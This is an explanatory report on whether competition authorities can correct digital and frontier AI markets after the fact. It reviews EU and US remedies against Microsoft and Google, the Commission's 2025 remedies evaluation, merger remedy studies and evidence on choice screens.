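# Can regulators correct AI markets after the fact? The evidence from remedies imposed on technology platforms

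## What does it mean to correct a market after the fact?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what a firm may do to gain or keep power over a market. In both the United States and the European Union, a firm may lawfully dominate a market because customers prefer its product. It breaks the law when it protects that position by shutting rivals out, for example by paying phone makers not to install a competitor's software. The provisions that matter most for large technology firms are Section 2 of the US Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation, and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position.

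A court or authority that finds a violation may impose a fine, which punishes the firm but leaves the market as it was. A remedy is meant to correct the market, and consists of whatever the court or authority orders the firm to do, or the firm promises to do, to end the infringement and undo its effects.

Correcting a market after the fact means that an authority acts once it has investigated and established harmful conduct. Courts and authorities have imposed remedies on Microsoft, Google and other technology platforms in this way since the late 1990s. Governments can instead set rules in advance, with duties that apply to named firms or activities without proof of a past infringement. They now face that choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and their development. The platform cases provide a long record of how well after-the-fact remedies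 work in digital markets.

### How a case runs

A case usually starts with a complaint from a rival or with an authority's own suspicions. Investigators demand internal documents, question customers and competitors, and work out which market the firm dominates. In the United States, the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission or a group of states must then sue and persuade a judge that the firm broke the law. The EU's executive, the European Commission, investigates and issues the decision itself, which the firm can challenge in the EU courts.

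American judges often hold separate hearings on the remedy after finding that a company broke the law. In the government's case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, and he ruled on the remedy in September 2025. The European Commission normally settles both questions in one decision. In *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, Tosini and Whelan (2025) count this among the weaknesses of the EU procedure. Tosini and Whelan, who helped write an evaluation of EU remedies for the Commission, suggest a separate remedy decision in the most complex cases, so that the design of the remedy gets full attention.

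The company can then appeal, which can take years. The Commission decided in 2017 that Google had illegally favoured its own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision only in September 2024 (Scott Morton and van den Boom, 2025, *Are competition authorities equipped to combat entrenched digital monopolies?*). In the EU, the order stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it, and an American judge can also pause an order or leave it in force. An appeal can also overturn the remedy. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld the core of the finding against Microsoft but threw out the order to break the company up.

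If the order stands, somebody has to check that the firm obeys it. Under some US judgments, a technical committee of experts helps the government enforce the technical duties. In Europe, that job can fall to a monitoring trustee, an independent party that checks how a firm carries out a particular remedy. The EU's General Court limited this option in the Microsoft case when it held that the Commission could not give its investigative powers to a trustee and make Microsoft pay for it. According to Tosini and Whelan, the Commission has not since appointed a trustee in a case with a formal finding of infringement. Trustees remain common where the firm offered the remedy itself.

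Orders about conduct usually expire after a set number of years. After that, only the general law binds the firm, and if the firm resumes its old conduct, the authority may have to build a new case.

### What a remedy is supposed to achieve

A behavioural remedy is an order about how a firm must act. Suppose a company runs the only app store on its phones and forbids app developers to mention the cheaper prices on their own websites. An order to drop that rule is a behavioural remedy. A structural remedy changes who owns what, such as an order to sell the app store to another company. Some remedies fall between the two, such as an airline's transfer of take-off and landing slots to a competitor.

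An app store owner that has dropped the clause still earns more when developers' customers pay inside the store, so it has a strong incentive to find another way to keep them paying there. An independent buyer of the store would have no phone business to protect. But a sale is hard to reverse if it turns out badly, and users can lose whatever they gained from having one company run both the phone and the store.

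Tosini and Whelan describe three aims that a remedy can have: to stop the infringing conduct, to prevent the firm from repeating it or getting round the ban, and to remove the conduct's anticompetitive effects. A plain order to cease covers only the conduct itself. The Commission now adds a standard clause that also forbids any conduct with an equivalent object or effect, because a firm can often reach the same result through a differently worded contract. Removing the effects is by far the hardest aim, and an order can completely stop the conduct without removing any of them.

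Ending anticompetitive conduct, even permanently, may not restore competition. Suppose a search company pays every phone maker to install only its search engine, and after ten years a court bans the payments. The company stops paying immediately, but its rivals have gone ten years without the queries they needed to learn what users want, so their results are worse. Phone makers are now free to choose, but they keep installing the leader's product because their customers prefer it. Judge Mehta reasoned similarly in the Google case. He ordered the company to share some of its data with competitors because its exclusive agreements had created a gap in scale, which led to a gap in quality.

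Compliance and effectiveness must therefore be assessed separately. A firm complies if it does what the remedy requires, but the remedy is effective only if it has the intended effect on the market. Tosini and Whelan point out that the two coincide if the aim was only to stop the conduct. If the aim is more ambitious, a firm can comply fully with a badly designed order without achieving that aim. Of the remedies examined in the Commission's evaluation, more had been fully implemented than had proved fully effective.

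### What the law allows in the United States and the EU

When American courts design a remedy, they start from the condition of the market. When the Supreme Court approved the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, it said the remedy had two parts, a ban on the unlawful acts and the dissolution of the combination behind them. In later rulings, courts described prying open a market that the defendant had closed. Judges have wide discretion over how to do this, and once the government has proved a violation, they resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour.

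Courts have less freedom to order breakups than other remedies. The appeals court in the Microsoft case warned judges to order divestiture, a forced sale, only with great caution and to require a clearer causal link between the illegal conduct and the firm's monopoly. Judge Mehta applied this test when he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, noting that lawful conduct had also done much to keep Google dominant.

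In the EU, Regulation 1/2003 sets out the Commission's enforcement powers. Under Article 7, one of the two routes it offers, the Commission finds an infringement and may impose any remedy that is proportionate to it and necessary to end it effectively. The Commission may impose a structural remedy only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if the equally effective behavioural remedy would burden the firm more. The text leaves the Commission free to order a sale that would work better than any rule of conduct, but in practice it has to show in advance that a rule of conduct nobody has yet tried would fall short.

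Article 9 lets the Commission settle a case by negotiation. The Commission sets out its concerns in a preliminary assessment, the firm offers commitments to meet them, and the Commission can make those commitments binding without finding an infringement. The ranking in Article 7 does not apply to commitments, so a firm may offer a sale that the Commission would have struggled to impose. The Commission must invite outside comment on a firm's commitments before it accepts them but, oddly, has no such duty before it imposes its own remedy.

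European lawyers also disagree about whether bringing an infringement "effectively to an end" includes rebuilding the competition it destroyed. EU law only recently adopted the language of restoring competition from the United States. Scott Morton, an American economist, and van den Boom, a Dutch-based competition lawyer, regard this as a serious handicap. They conclude that the EU's remedies against Google failed to restore competition, partly because of current readings of proportionality and the high bar for structural measures. Their verdict on Google calls for some caution, because Scott Morton is a retained expert for British advertisers in a claim against the company. They argue that US courts have more room to act, but concede that this matters little if the courts are unwilling to use it. US courts have so far not broken up Microsoft or Google.

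Reform of the European rules is under way, but it has not changed the ranking of remedies. The evaluation that Tosini and Whelan worked on recommended dropping the preference for behavioural remedies and choosing case by case, according to what is effective and proportionate. In *Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for a clearer statement of which remedies the Commission can order. As of April 2026, the European Commission's web page *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* listed a public consultation and a workshop, both held in 2025, but no proposal. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the plan was to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, consult the European Parliament late that year, and reach agreement among the member states from 2027, so new rules could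 not have taken effect before then even on schedule. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of an adopted proposal.

### Why platform markets are hard to reopen

In many industries, banning the illegal conduct does much to restore competition, because customers will move to a cheaper or better supplier once nothing stops them. But platform markets have several features that keep customers from switching even after the conduct has ended.

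Network effects arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Developers write apps for the phone operating system with the most users, and users buy the phones with the most apps. A newcomer with a better operating system but no apps attracts neither group.

Scale matters because a company incurs most of the cost before it serves its first customer. A search company must crawl and index the web whether it answers a million queries a day or a billion. The leader spreads that cost over far more users than a small rival can.

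Data gives a search company with many users a further advantage, because each query and click helps it learn which results people wanted and improve later ones. Rivals with fewer users learn more slowly, especially about rare queries.

A default is the product that a device or program uses unless the user changes the setting. Many people never change it, even when it takes only a few seconds. About a fifth of all searches in the United States are made in Chrome, which uses Google search by default.

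A market tips when these forces build on one another and a modest lead grows until one firm has nearly the whole market. The lead then sustains itself without any further illegal conduct. An order that would have kept the market open in its third year may therefore have little effect in its tenth.

### How to tell whether a remedy worked

To measure the effect of a remedy, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, and the technology in digital markets usually changes too quickly for a simple before-and-after comparison to be informative. Generative AI became a serious threat to search engines while the Google case was still running, as Judge Mehta acknowledged. If Google's share of searches falls over the next few years, the court's order or competition from chatbots could be the cause.

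A market that does not change after a remedy is no easier to interpret. The remedy may have been weak, or the illegal conduct may never have done much harm. Tosini and Whelan add that a decision often bans the old conduct and imposes new duties on the same day, which makes it difficult to attribute the result to either one.

Difference-in-differences, a common way around part of this problem, compares the change in a group that received the remedy with the change over the same period in a group that did not. For example, if country A ordered phone makers to let users pick a search engine from a list and the similar country B did nothing, the method would compare the change in A with the change in B.

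| | Rivals' share before | Rivals' share a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (order) | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Country B (no order) | 9% | 13% | +4 points |

Rivals gained six points in country A, which had the order, but they also gained four in country B, which did not, perhaps because a popular new search engine appeared in both countries. The estimated effect of the order is the difference between the two gains, 6 − 4 = 2 points, rather than the full six.

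The estimate assumes that rivals in A would also have gained four points without the order, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can check whether rivals' gains in the two countries were similar in earlier years. The comparison is also weaker if the remedy affects B. A phone maker that prefers to sell one version of its software might show the list to some users in B too. Part of B's four-point gain would then be an effect of the order, and the two-point estimate would be too low.

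A remedy may have a measurable effect and still not achieve its aim. In the example, the order helped rivals, but the dominant firm still has 84% of searches in country A. That may count as success if the aim was to give users a free choice, but probably not if it was to restore competition.

The record of past remedies can inform when governments should intervene in frontier AI markets. If after-the-fact remedies tend to arrive late or change little, the case for acting early is stronger, because a government that waits may find a market it can no longer reopen to competition. The case for waiting is stronger if rules set in advance, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act for the largest platforms, tend to fail to work as intended. Both could be true, in which case the choice would depend on which mistake does more harm and which a government can still undo.

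## How often have European antitrust remedies worked?

In February 2025, the European Commission published the first systematic evaluation of its antitrust remedies, *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*. The law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA carried it out for the Commission's competition department, with Thomas Hoehn, a monitoring trustee, and Peter Whelan, a law professor at the University of Leeds. Of the remedies the team could judge, three quarters were carried out in full, but fewer than half fully achieved their aim.

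Both figures rest on only twelve verdicts, and few of those concern digital platforms.

### How the team judged a remedy

The team began with all 108 decisions that the Commission took between 2003 and 2022 in cases other than cartels (secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or share out customers). Of these, 57 were findings of infringement under Article 7 and 51 were negotiated settlements under Article 9. According to Tosini and Whelan, about 80% of the Article 7 decisions only ordered the firm to stop. The other twelve and the 51 settlements make 63 decisions with a remedy beyond an order to stop.

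The researchers picked twelve of the 63 for close study. They read the official documents, searched public sources and questioned the Commission officials who had handled each case, the companies bound by the remedy, and trustees, customers and competitors. They held 60 interviews, some of them in writing, and the answers often led to further questions. They then judged each remedy separately on implementation, which corresponds to compliance, and on effectiveness.

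The evaluation had to be qualitative because a more rigorous quantitative analysis would have covered far fewer cases, according to *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025), a set of slides by one of the NERA economists on the team. Nobody estimated what would have happened without the remedy. A rating of "fully effective" was based on documents and interviews, and most of the people interviewed had an interest in the result. The officials were judging their own work, the companies had reason to say they had complied, and their competitors had reason to complain.

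The team measured each remedy against the aim stated in the Commission's decision, so a remedy with a modest aim could count as fully effective even if the market barely changed.

### The thirteen verdicts

The twelve cases contain thirteen remedies, because the 2004 decision against Microsoft imposed two. In the table, "mixed" means a behavioural remedy with structural elements.

| Case and year | What the firm had to do | Type | Article | Carried out | Effective |
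|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004 | Offer Windows without its media player | Behavioural | 7 | Fully | No |
| Microsoft, 2004 | Give rivals technical information | Behavioural | 7 | Partly | Partly |
| Mastercard, 2007 | Limit fees between banks on card payments | Behavioural | 7 | No | No |
| Rambus, 2009 | Cap royalties on memory-chip patents | Behavioural | 9 | Fully | Partly |
| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia, 2010 | Release airport slots | Mixed | 9 | Partly | Partly |
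| ENI, 2010 | Sell stakes in gas pipelines | Structural | 9 | Fully | Partly |
| E-books, 2012 | Change contracts between publishers and Apple | Behavioural | 9 | Fully | Partly |
| Deutsche Bahn, 2013 | Open infrastructure to rivals and separate operations | Mixed | 9 | Fully | Fully |
| Motorola, 2014 | Remove clauses from patent licences | Behavioural | 7 | Fully | Fully |
| ARA, 2016 | Sell part of its waste-collection network | Structural | 7 | Fully | Fully |
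| AB InBev, 2019 | Label beer in more than one language | Behavioural | 7 | Fully | Fully |
| Broadcom, 2020 | Drop exclusivity clauses for chips | Behavioural | 9 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Aspen, 2021 | Cut the prices of cancer medicines | Behavioural | 9 | Fully | Fully |

The team reached no firm conclusion on Broadcom. Companies carried out nine of the other twelve remedies in full (75%). Of the twelve, five were fully effective (42%), five were partly effective, and two had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. Complete failure was therefore uncommon, although "partly effective" can cover anything from a slight improvement to a nearly complete solution.

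Twelve cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if the team had drawn them at random, which it did not, five successes out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 72%.

Four companies complied fully with their remedies, but the remedies achieved their aims only partly or not at all. Microsoft, for example, produced the version of Windows that the Commission wanted, but the team found no effect. Tosini and Whelan conclude from such cases that the design of remedies has not always suited their objectives.

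Some remedies came too late to have their full effect. The Commission had accused Rambus, a patent-holding company, of misleading an industry body into adopting a standard that relied on Rambus's patents and then charging excessive royalties. Rambus capped the royalties as it had promised. But by then the market had adapted to the old rates, and prices fell less than expected, according to *Fixing the fix?*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the evaluation.

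Mastercard is the only case in which the team found that the company had not implemented the remedy at all. Arenas nonetheless credits the case with preparing the way for the EU's 2015 regulation of card fees, which applied to the whole industry. That influence would count in the remedy's favour on a broader definition of effectiveness, which Tosini and Whelan also discuss, but the regulation came eight years after the decision and worked by setting rules in advance.

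### Did structural remedies do better, or only later ones?

Tosini and Whelan report that purely behavioural remedies were less effective than structural or mixed ones. Wolters Kluwer goes further and describes structural remedies as always implemented and generally effective. The sample contained two structural remedies, and both companies made the required sale, but only the remedy for ARA, an Austrian recycling company, was rated fully effective. The remedy for ENI, an Italian energy company, was rated partly effective.

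Adding the two mixed remedies to the structural group does not help much. Two of the four remedies with a structural element were fully effective, compared with three of the eight purely behavioural ones. If the team had judged Deutsche Bahn's remedy partly rather than fully effective, the structural group would have fallen to one in four and the ranking would have reversed. Companies fully carried out three quarters of the remedies in each group. Both complete failures were behavioural, which favours structural remedies, but both date from before 2008.

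Differences in supervision also make it hard to compare structural and behavioural remedies. Trustees monitored every structural remedy that the Commission accepted under Article 9 between 2003 and 2022, but only about half of the purely behavioural ones. If structural remedies do work better, the monitoring may be part of the reason.

Success was much more closely associated with the date of the decision than with the type of remedy. None of the seven remedies from 2012 or earlier was fully effective, whether behavioural, mixed or structural. All five remedies from 2013 onwards that received a verdict on their effectiveness were fully effective, and three of those were purely behavioural.

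The team infers that the Commission's practice improved. This may well be true, since the Commission had learned from its early cases. But the later remedies also look easier. Motorola had to take clauses out of patent licences, AB InBev had to change its beer labels, and Aspen had to lower its prices. A firm can do each of these by itself, and an outsider can check the result. Unlike the media player remedy, none of them depended on customers leaving a product they already used. The newest remedies have also had less time to fail. Aspen's obligations were still in force when the team judged them.

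The choice of cases may also have made the later years look better than they were. The team left out decisions still under appeal, most of which were recent.

### The missing Google cases

Three of the twelve Article 7 decisions that imposed more than an order to stop were against Google. They concerned its price-comparison service, its Android phone software and its advertising contracts with other websites. All three were before the courts when the team chose its cases, so it excluded them, along with a decision on the rules of the International Skating Union. It also excluded a decision on music copyright societies that the courts had annulled. That left seven eligible decisions, and the team chose the five it considered most important.

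This rule is reasonable, because the courts might still have changed or cancelled the Google remedies, and officials and companies can say little about a case they are still fighting. But a firm is more likely to fight a decision that would seriously hurt its business, so the rule excluded disputes in which a powerful company had the most to lose. It also excluded nearly everything the Commission had ordered a digital platform to do since the Microsoft case.

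For Article 9, the team had to choose seven of 49 eligible settlements. It ranked them by an index of importance based on factors such as the length of the decision, downloads from the Commission's website, mentions in the academic literature and the space given to the remedy in the press release. It then chose the highest-ranking cases while ensuring a mix of industries, years and types of remedy. The seven did not include Microsoft's 2009 commitments to offer Windows users in Europe a choice of web browsers.

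A sample of prominent cases suits a study of how remedies succeed or fail, but it cannot give a success rate for all 63. Prominent cases may be harder than average, which would make the Commission's record look worse than it is. Leaving out the Google cases probably makes the record look better, because Scott Morton and van den Boom judge those remedies to have failed.

The 42% is weak evidence about platforms, because only the two Microsoft remedies were aimed at a dominant digital platform. One had no effect and the other partly worked. The e-books case also concerned online sales, but it targeted an arrangement between Apple and several publishers. Motorola, Rambus and Broadcom are technology companies, but their cases concerned patents or components.

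The evaluators' independence is a smaller concern. Several had advised on past cases, as specialists in this field usually have, and they declared this to the Commission before it awarded the contract. NERA and Hoehn took no part in judging the Microsoft remedies, and Hoehn also stayed out of the Mastercard case. These safeguards address only ties to companies. The Commission still paid for a study of its own work, although the results do not reflect well on it.

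### The larger record from mergers

Competition authorities have studied merger remedies for longer than antitrust remedies. When two merging firms compete, an authority can approve the deal on condition that they sell one of the overlapping businesses. The European Commission's *Merger Remedies Study* (2005) reviewed past conditions of this kind two decades before anyone did the same for EU antitrust remedies.

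The best-known American study is *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012*, which the Federal Trade Commission published in 2017. It examined 89 orders, 50 of them through interviews and sales data, and concluded that more than 80% of those 50 had maintained or restored competition. Every sale of a complete, functioning business succeeded, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets, such as a single factory or brand.

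John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, had reached a much less favourable view in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015). He pooled published studies of prices after American mergers and found that, on average, prices had risen even where the authorities had imposed a remedy. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that he had too few mergers from too few industries to support his conclusions, and that he had not properly accounted for how precise each estimate was. Kwoka rejected their criticism.

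The dispute is partly about method. The price studies Kwoka used are meant to estimate what prices would have been without the merger, which interviews cannot do, but they exist only for mergers that researchers chose to study and had data on. The FTC covered its own orders far more completely, but it was evaluating its own work.

Even the FTC's higher figure is a poor guide to platform cases. A merger remedy usually preserves existing competition, because the authority acts before the firms combine or soon afterwards. The business for sale has its own customers and often its own managers. A remedy against a dominant platform has to restore competition that may have disappeared years earlier, and there may be no separate business to sell.

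### What became of the recommendations

The evaluation ends with eighteen recommendations. It recommends that, wherever feasible, remedies do more than stop the conduct. It also recommends dropping the Article 7 ranking of remedy types, which national competition authorities in the EU already do without under the ECN+ directive.

Monitoring trustees would become the default, and a change in the law would let the Commission make infringing companies pay for them. The Commission would also market-test its planned Article 7 remedies by seeking outside comment, as it already does for commitments. Other proposals include published guidance on remedies, independent technical advisers for difficult cases and a permanent remedies unit inside the Commission.

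The thirteen verdicts support some of these recommendations better than others. Companies can comply with a remedy without making it effective, which is a good reason to test remedies before imposing them. But only two of the six market-tested Article 9 remedies with a verdict were fully effective, compared with three of the six under Article 7. It is also easier to argue for dropping the ranking of remedy types on principle than from two forced sales, because the ranking hampers the Commission whether or not sales work better on average.

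Wolters Kluwer thought the Commission was unlikely to carry on as before. But when the Commission set out its options for reform in July 2025, in *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), it proposed no changes to the ranking, trustees or market testing. Respondents to the consultation raised remedies anyway, and the Commission listed the subject among those outside its questions. In early December 2026, the EU rules still contained none of these three changes.

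The reform plans did take up interim measures, which are temporary orders that the Commission can issue while it is still investigating. The evaluation recommends using them more often in urgent cases. Paul, Weiss' *20 Years of Antitrust Remedies in Review* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that they stop the conduct early and give the company less to gain from dragging out the investigation. This matters because an Article 7 case takes 45 months on average. However, there is almost no evidence from past use. At the time of the evaluation, the Commission had imposed interim measures under the current rules only on Broadcom, whose case is the one without a verdict.

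To impose interim measures, the Commission must show a likely infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, lawyers at Linklaters, call this test too strict and note that 12 national authorities in the EU apply an easier one, while 15 use the same standard as the Commission. The options published in 2025 include changing the test, speeding up the procedure, or both. Many respondents were in favour. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, objected that a lower threshold would stop more conduct that later turns out to be lawful and good for competition.

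The Commission has acted early in an AI market without waiting for the new rules. In June 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants while its antitrust investigation continued (EUbusiness, *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU*, 2026).

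## Do choice screens and changed defaults move users?

Economists have measured the effects of Microsoft's 2009 browser commitments and similar measures more closely than those of any other remedy against a digital platform. Some of these measures use a choice screen, which makes users pick a browser or search engine from a list. Others make a rival's product the default, so users have to switch if they want the leader's.

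Choice screens alone have rarely reduced the leader's market share by more than about two percentage points. Changed defaults can reduce it by ten points or more, but they also leave some people with a product they do not want.

### The browser screen on Windows

Microsoft suggested a browser choice screen in 1999, while it was negotiating with the US Department of Justice, as Ostrovsky recounts in *Choice Screen Auctions* (2020). Those negotiations did not produce one, but in 2009 the European Commission accepted the idea to settle its own case. The Commission objected that tying Internet Explorer to Windows put the browser on more than 90% of personal computers regardless of its quality. From 2010 to 2014, Windows users in Europe saw a screen that let them install other browsers alongside Internet Explorer or instead of it.

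Microsoft did not fully keep its promise to show the choice screen. From May 2011 to July 2012, a technical error left it out of one version of Windows, so about 15 million users did not see it. Microsoft accepted responsibility, and the Commission fined it €561 million, or roughly €37 for each of those users.

The fine concerned only compliance. Early signs of effectiveness were promising. Opera, a small browser company, announced in March 2010 that its downloads in Europe had more than doubled. In 2019, the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, cited past experience as evidence that choice screens can work.

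But Internet Explorer was losing users worldwide in those years, with or without a choice screen. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) separates the screen's effect from this general decline. Vasquez Duque, a legal scholar at New York University, had earlier compared Europe with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and found that the screen lowered Internet Explorer's share by at most two percentage points. A newer estimate, which covers the first year and draws on all high-income countries, is 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.6). Opera's announcement is compatible with this, because Opera had few users to begin with and some people who downloaded it may have gone back to their old browser.

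### Android phones in Europe, Russia and Turkey

In July 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.3 billion for requiring phone makers to install its search app and Chrome browser if they wanted the Play Store, the main app store on Android phones. Google then agreed to offer Android users in Europe a choice screen, which went through three designs.

Google's first choice screen, from April 2019, offered people extra search and browser apps when they opened the Play Store after an update. In March 2020, Google replaced it with a screen that asked people to choose a search engine while they set up a new phone. Google's engine was listed for free, but rivals had to bid for the other three places. From September 2021, places were free, and the five most popular search engines in each country always appeared.

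The paid version could favor search engines that earned more per user over those that more people wanted. In each country, the three highest bidders won a place, but they paid only when a user picked them. Ostrovsky gives an example with one place and two bidders. Search engine A earns $10 from each user, and 10% of the people who see it on the list choose it. Search engine B earns $20 from each user, but 1% choose it. Appearing on the screen is therefore worth $1 per showing to A and 20 cents to B. But B can bid more per user, so it wins the place, and Google keeps 99% of the users instead of 90%. The results of the first three auctions are consistent with this. One search engine won a place in all 31 countries every time, although it had fewer than 50,000 installations worldwide, while Bing and DuckDuckGo each had more than 10 million.

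Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, measured how Google's share of mobile searches changed after regulators acted against its defaults in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Russia and Turkey. They used difference-in-differences, comparing these places with countries where regulators had not acted. Google's share fell by less than 1 percentage point in the EEA, but by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

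Part of the explanation is that few Europeans saw the screen. After Google settled with Russia's competition authority in 2017, all Android users there were shown it, but Europe's 2020 version went only to people with new phones. In an online appendix, Decarolis and colleagues estimate that it had reached about a third of Android devices after six quarters. People who saw it chose Google about 95% of the time, while Google's share had been 98.7% before. If every phone had shown the screen, Google would have lost about 3.5 points. This calculation is rough because it depends on assumptions about how fast people replace their phones, but it suggests that wider exposure alone would not have produced the Russian result.

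The auction seems to have mattered less than Ostrovsky's example suggests. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that Google lost 0.35 points while rivals had to pay for places and 0.49 points once places were free, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Google's loss was likely to grow somewhat anyway, because more people had bought new phones by then.

Russia and Turkey also had a rival to Google that many people already knew, the Russian search company Yandex. In a 2023 draft, Decarolis and colleagues concluded that a choice screen can hardly affect competition unless a challenger can match Google's quality or has the means and motivation to invest in the local market. Yandex was such a challenger in both countries. In Russia, the screen listed only Google, Yandex and Mail.ru, and Google also had to end its exclusive contracts with phone makers.

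In September 2018, Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to stop requiring phone makers to set its search engine as the default, and prohibited payments that would have the same effect. It did not use a choice screen. In May 2020, Yandex announced that it had become the default search engine on Huawei phones in Turkey. European phone makers were also free to drop Google's apps, but Google could still pay them for a prominent position, and Decarolis and colleagues suspect that this is why so little changed in Europe.

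Vasquez Duque fairly criticizes people for citing the Russian and Turkish results as evidence that choice screens can substantially weaken a dominant firm. Users in Turkey did not have to choose anything, and the Russian screen was part of a much larger package. The Turkish figure may also not be entirely due to the order, since US export restrictions had given Huawei its own reasons to look for an alternative to Google.

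But the evidence does not support Vasquez Duque's further claim that forced choice typically changes the behaviour of no more than 2% of the people subjected to it. The 2% is a change in the share of a whole market, including people who never saw a choice screen. Among Europeans who saw one on their phones, the estimate is closer to 3.5%.

### Browser screens under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance, but its choice screens work like the earlier remedies and reached far more people. Since 7 March 2024, the Act has required Apple and Google to show a browser choice screen on phones in the EU. Google must also let users choose a search engine on Android and in Chrome on other systems, according to Google's *The choice screens*.

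*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Firefox, Mozilla's browser, in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. It found that, from 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iOS, Apple's phone system, and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the screens. Averaged over the period since March 2024, the increases were 60% on iOS and 6% on Android. A revision in November 2026 changed the 113% figure for iOS to 91% and the 12% figure for Android to 13%, as Nordqvist reports in *Browser choice screens lifted Firefox usage in Europe, researchers find* (2026).

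Apple and Google carried out the same duty differently. Apple showed its screen to everyone who opened its Safari browser after updating their phone. At first people could tap "Not Now" and keep using Safari. A later version removed that option, made people scroll through the whole list, and put the browser they chose in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Apple showed this version to people who still had Safari as their default, even if they had seen the first one. Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset phones, and usually left the Chrome icon in its prominent position whatever the user chose.

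The Firefox figures follow this pattern. On iOS, the estimated increase was 12% in the first month, 43% in the second, 59% by the tenth, and 98% in the thirteenth, after the stricter version came out. On Android, there was no visible effect in the first month, and growth was slow. Akesson and colleagues cannot separate the effect of each design feature, but they roughly estimate the increase among Android users who saw a screen. In a survey, 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If 36% of Android users saw the screen, a 12% increase overall means an increase of about 33% among those who saw it. If none of the Samsung phones showed it, the figure would be about 68%.

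The study has close ties to Mozilla, which benefits from its conclusion. Two of the seven authors work for Mozilla, which also supplied the data and had paid for an earlier project by four of the others. That project appears to be the experiment in *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (Akesson, Luca and colleagues, 2023), which Mozilla commissioned and whose authors were paid. The 2026 paper discloses these ties, but Mozilla promoted the results in a blog post, *Six Million Selections Later*, that attributes them to "independent researchers".

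The ties are a reason to want a replication with other data, but they do not make the result implausible. The increase is large, begins when the screens appear, and is greatest on the system that showed them to the most people. It has also lasted, which counts against the idea that people try a new browser and soon go back.

Vasquez Duque studied the same rule with data from StatCounter, which estimates market shares from visits to a large number of websites. In those estimates, the DMA lowered Google's share of searches by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 points. Firefox and Opera each gained less than half a point. The data end in early 2025, before much of the increase that Akesson and colleagues found. Chrome's result is hard to interpret because Chrome is the default on most Android phones but competes with the default on iPhones, where the choice screen could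 bring it users.

Browser choice screens began on Windows, but Windows has none under the DMA. The DMA requires one only where the Commission has designated the company's browser as a gatekeeper service, and the Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's Edge. The EU's General Court upheld that decision, as Thurrott reported in *EU General Court Confirms That Microsoft Edge is Not a Gatekeeper* (2026). Mozilla says this leaves about 310 million desktop and laptop computers in the EU without an equivalent choice.

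### How a browser can double while the leader barely moves

Mozilla describes the DMA screens as a clear success, while Vasquez Duque calls their effect minimal. Both can be right about the numbers. If a choice screen persuades ten of 1,000 iPhone users to switch from the leading browser to a small one, the small browser may grow substantially even though only 1% of users switched.

| | Users before | Users after | Change in users | Change in market share |
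|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading browser | 900 | 890 | −1.1% | −1 point |
| Small browser | 10 | 20 | +100% | +1 point |
| All others | 90 | 90 | 0% | 0 points |

The small browser has doubled, but the leader has fallen only from 90% to 89%, losing one user in ninety. The change would therefore look much larger in a headline about the small browser than in one about the leader.

The real figures are similar. Akesson and colleagues put the increase in Firefox use at 26% across both phone systems. Firefox averaged about 4.8 million daily users on mobile devices in the EU during the study, so an increase of that size is roughly a million devices in a union of about 450 million people, which is consistent with a gain of less than half a percentage point. The Android search screen also looks more successful when the gain is compared with the rivals' starting share, which rose from 1.3% of mobile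 searches before the screen to nearly 5% among people who saw it.

The iOS screen therefore helped people who wanted another browser to get one, but did little to loosen the leader's hold on the market.

### Why do people keep choosing Google?

Vasquez Duque thinks the effects are small because most people prefer Google and Chrome. On this view, defaults matter little and regulators are trying to solve the wrong problem. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this with an experiment on desktop computers in the United States. They found that most people prefer Google, but that many have never properly tried the alternative.

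In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited 2,354 people who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept the extension for two months. Of these, 96% used Google, and the rest used Microsoft's Bing. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups, including a control group.

In one experiment, some participants had to choose a search engine and were shown how to make it their default. Only 1.1% of Google users switched to Bing, while 16% of Bing users switched to Google. A choice screen on every computer could therefore increase Google's share.

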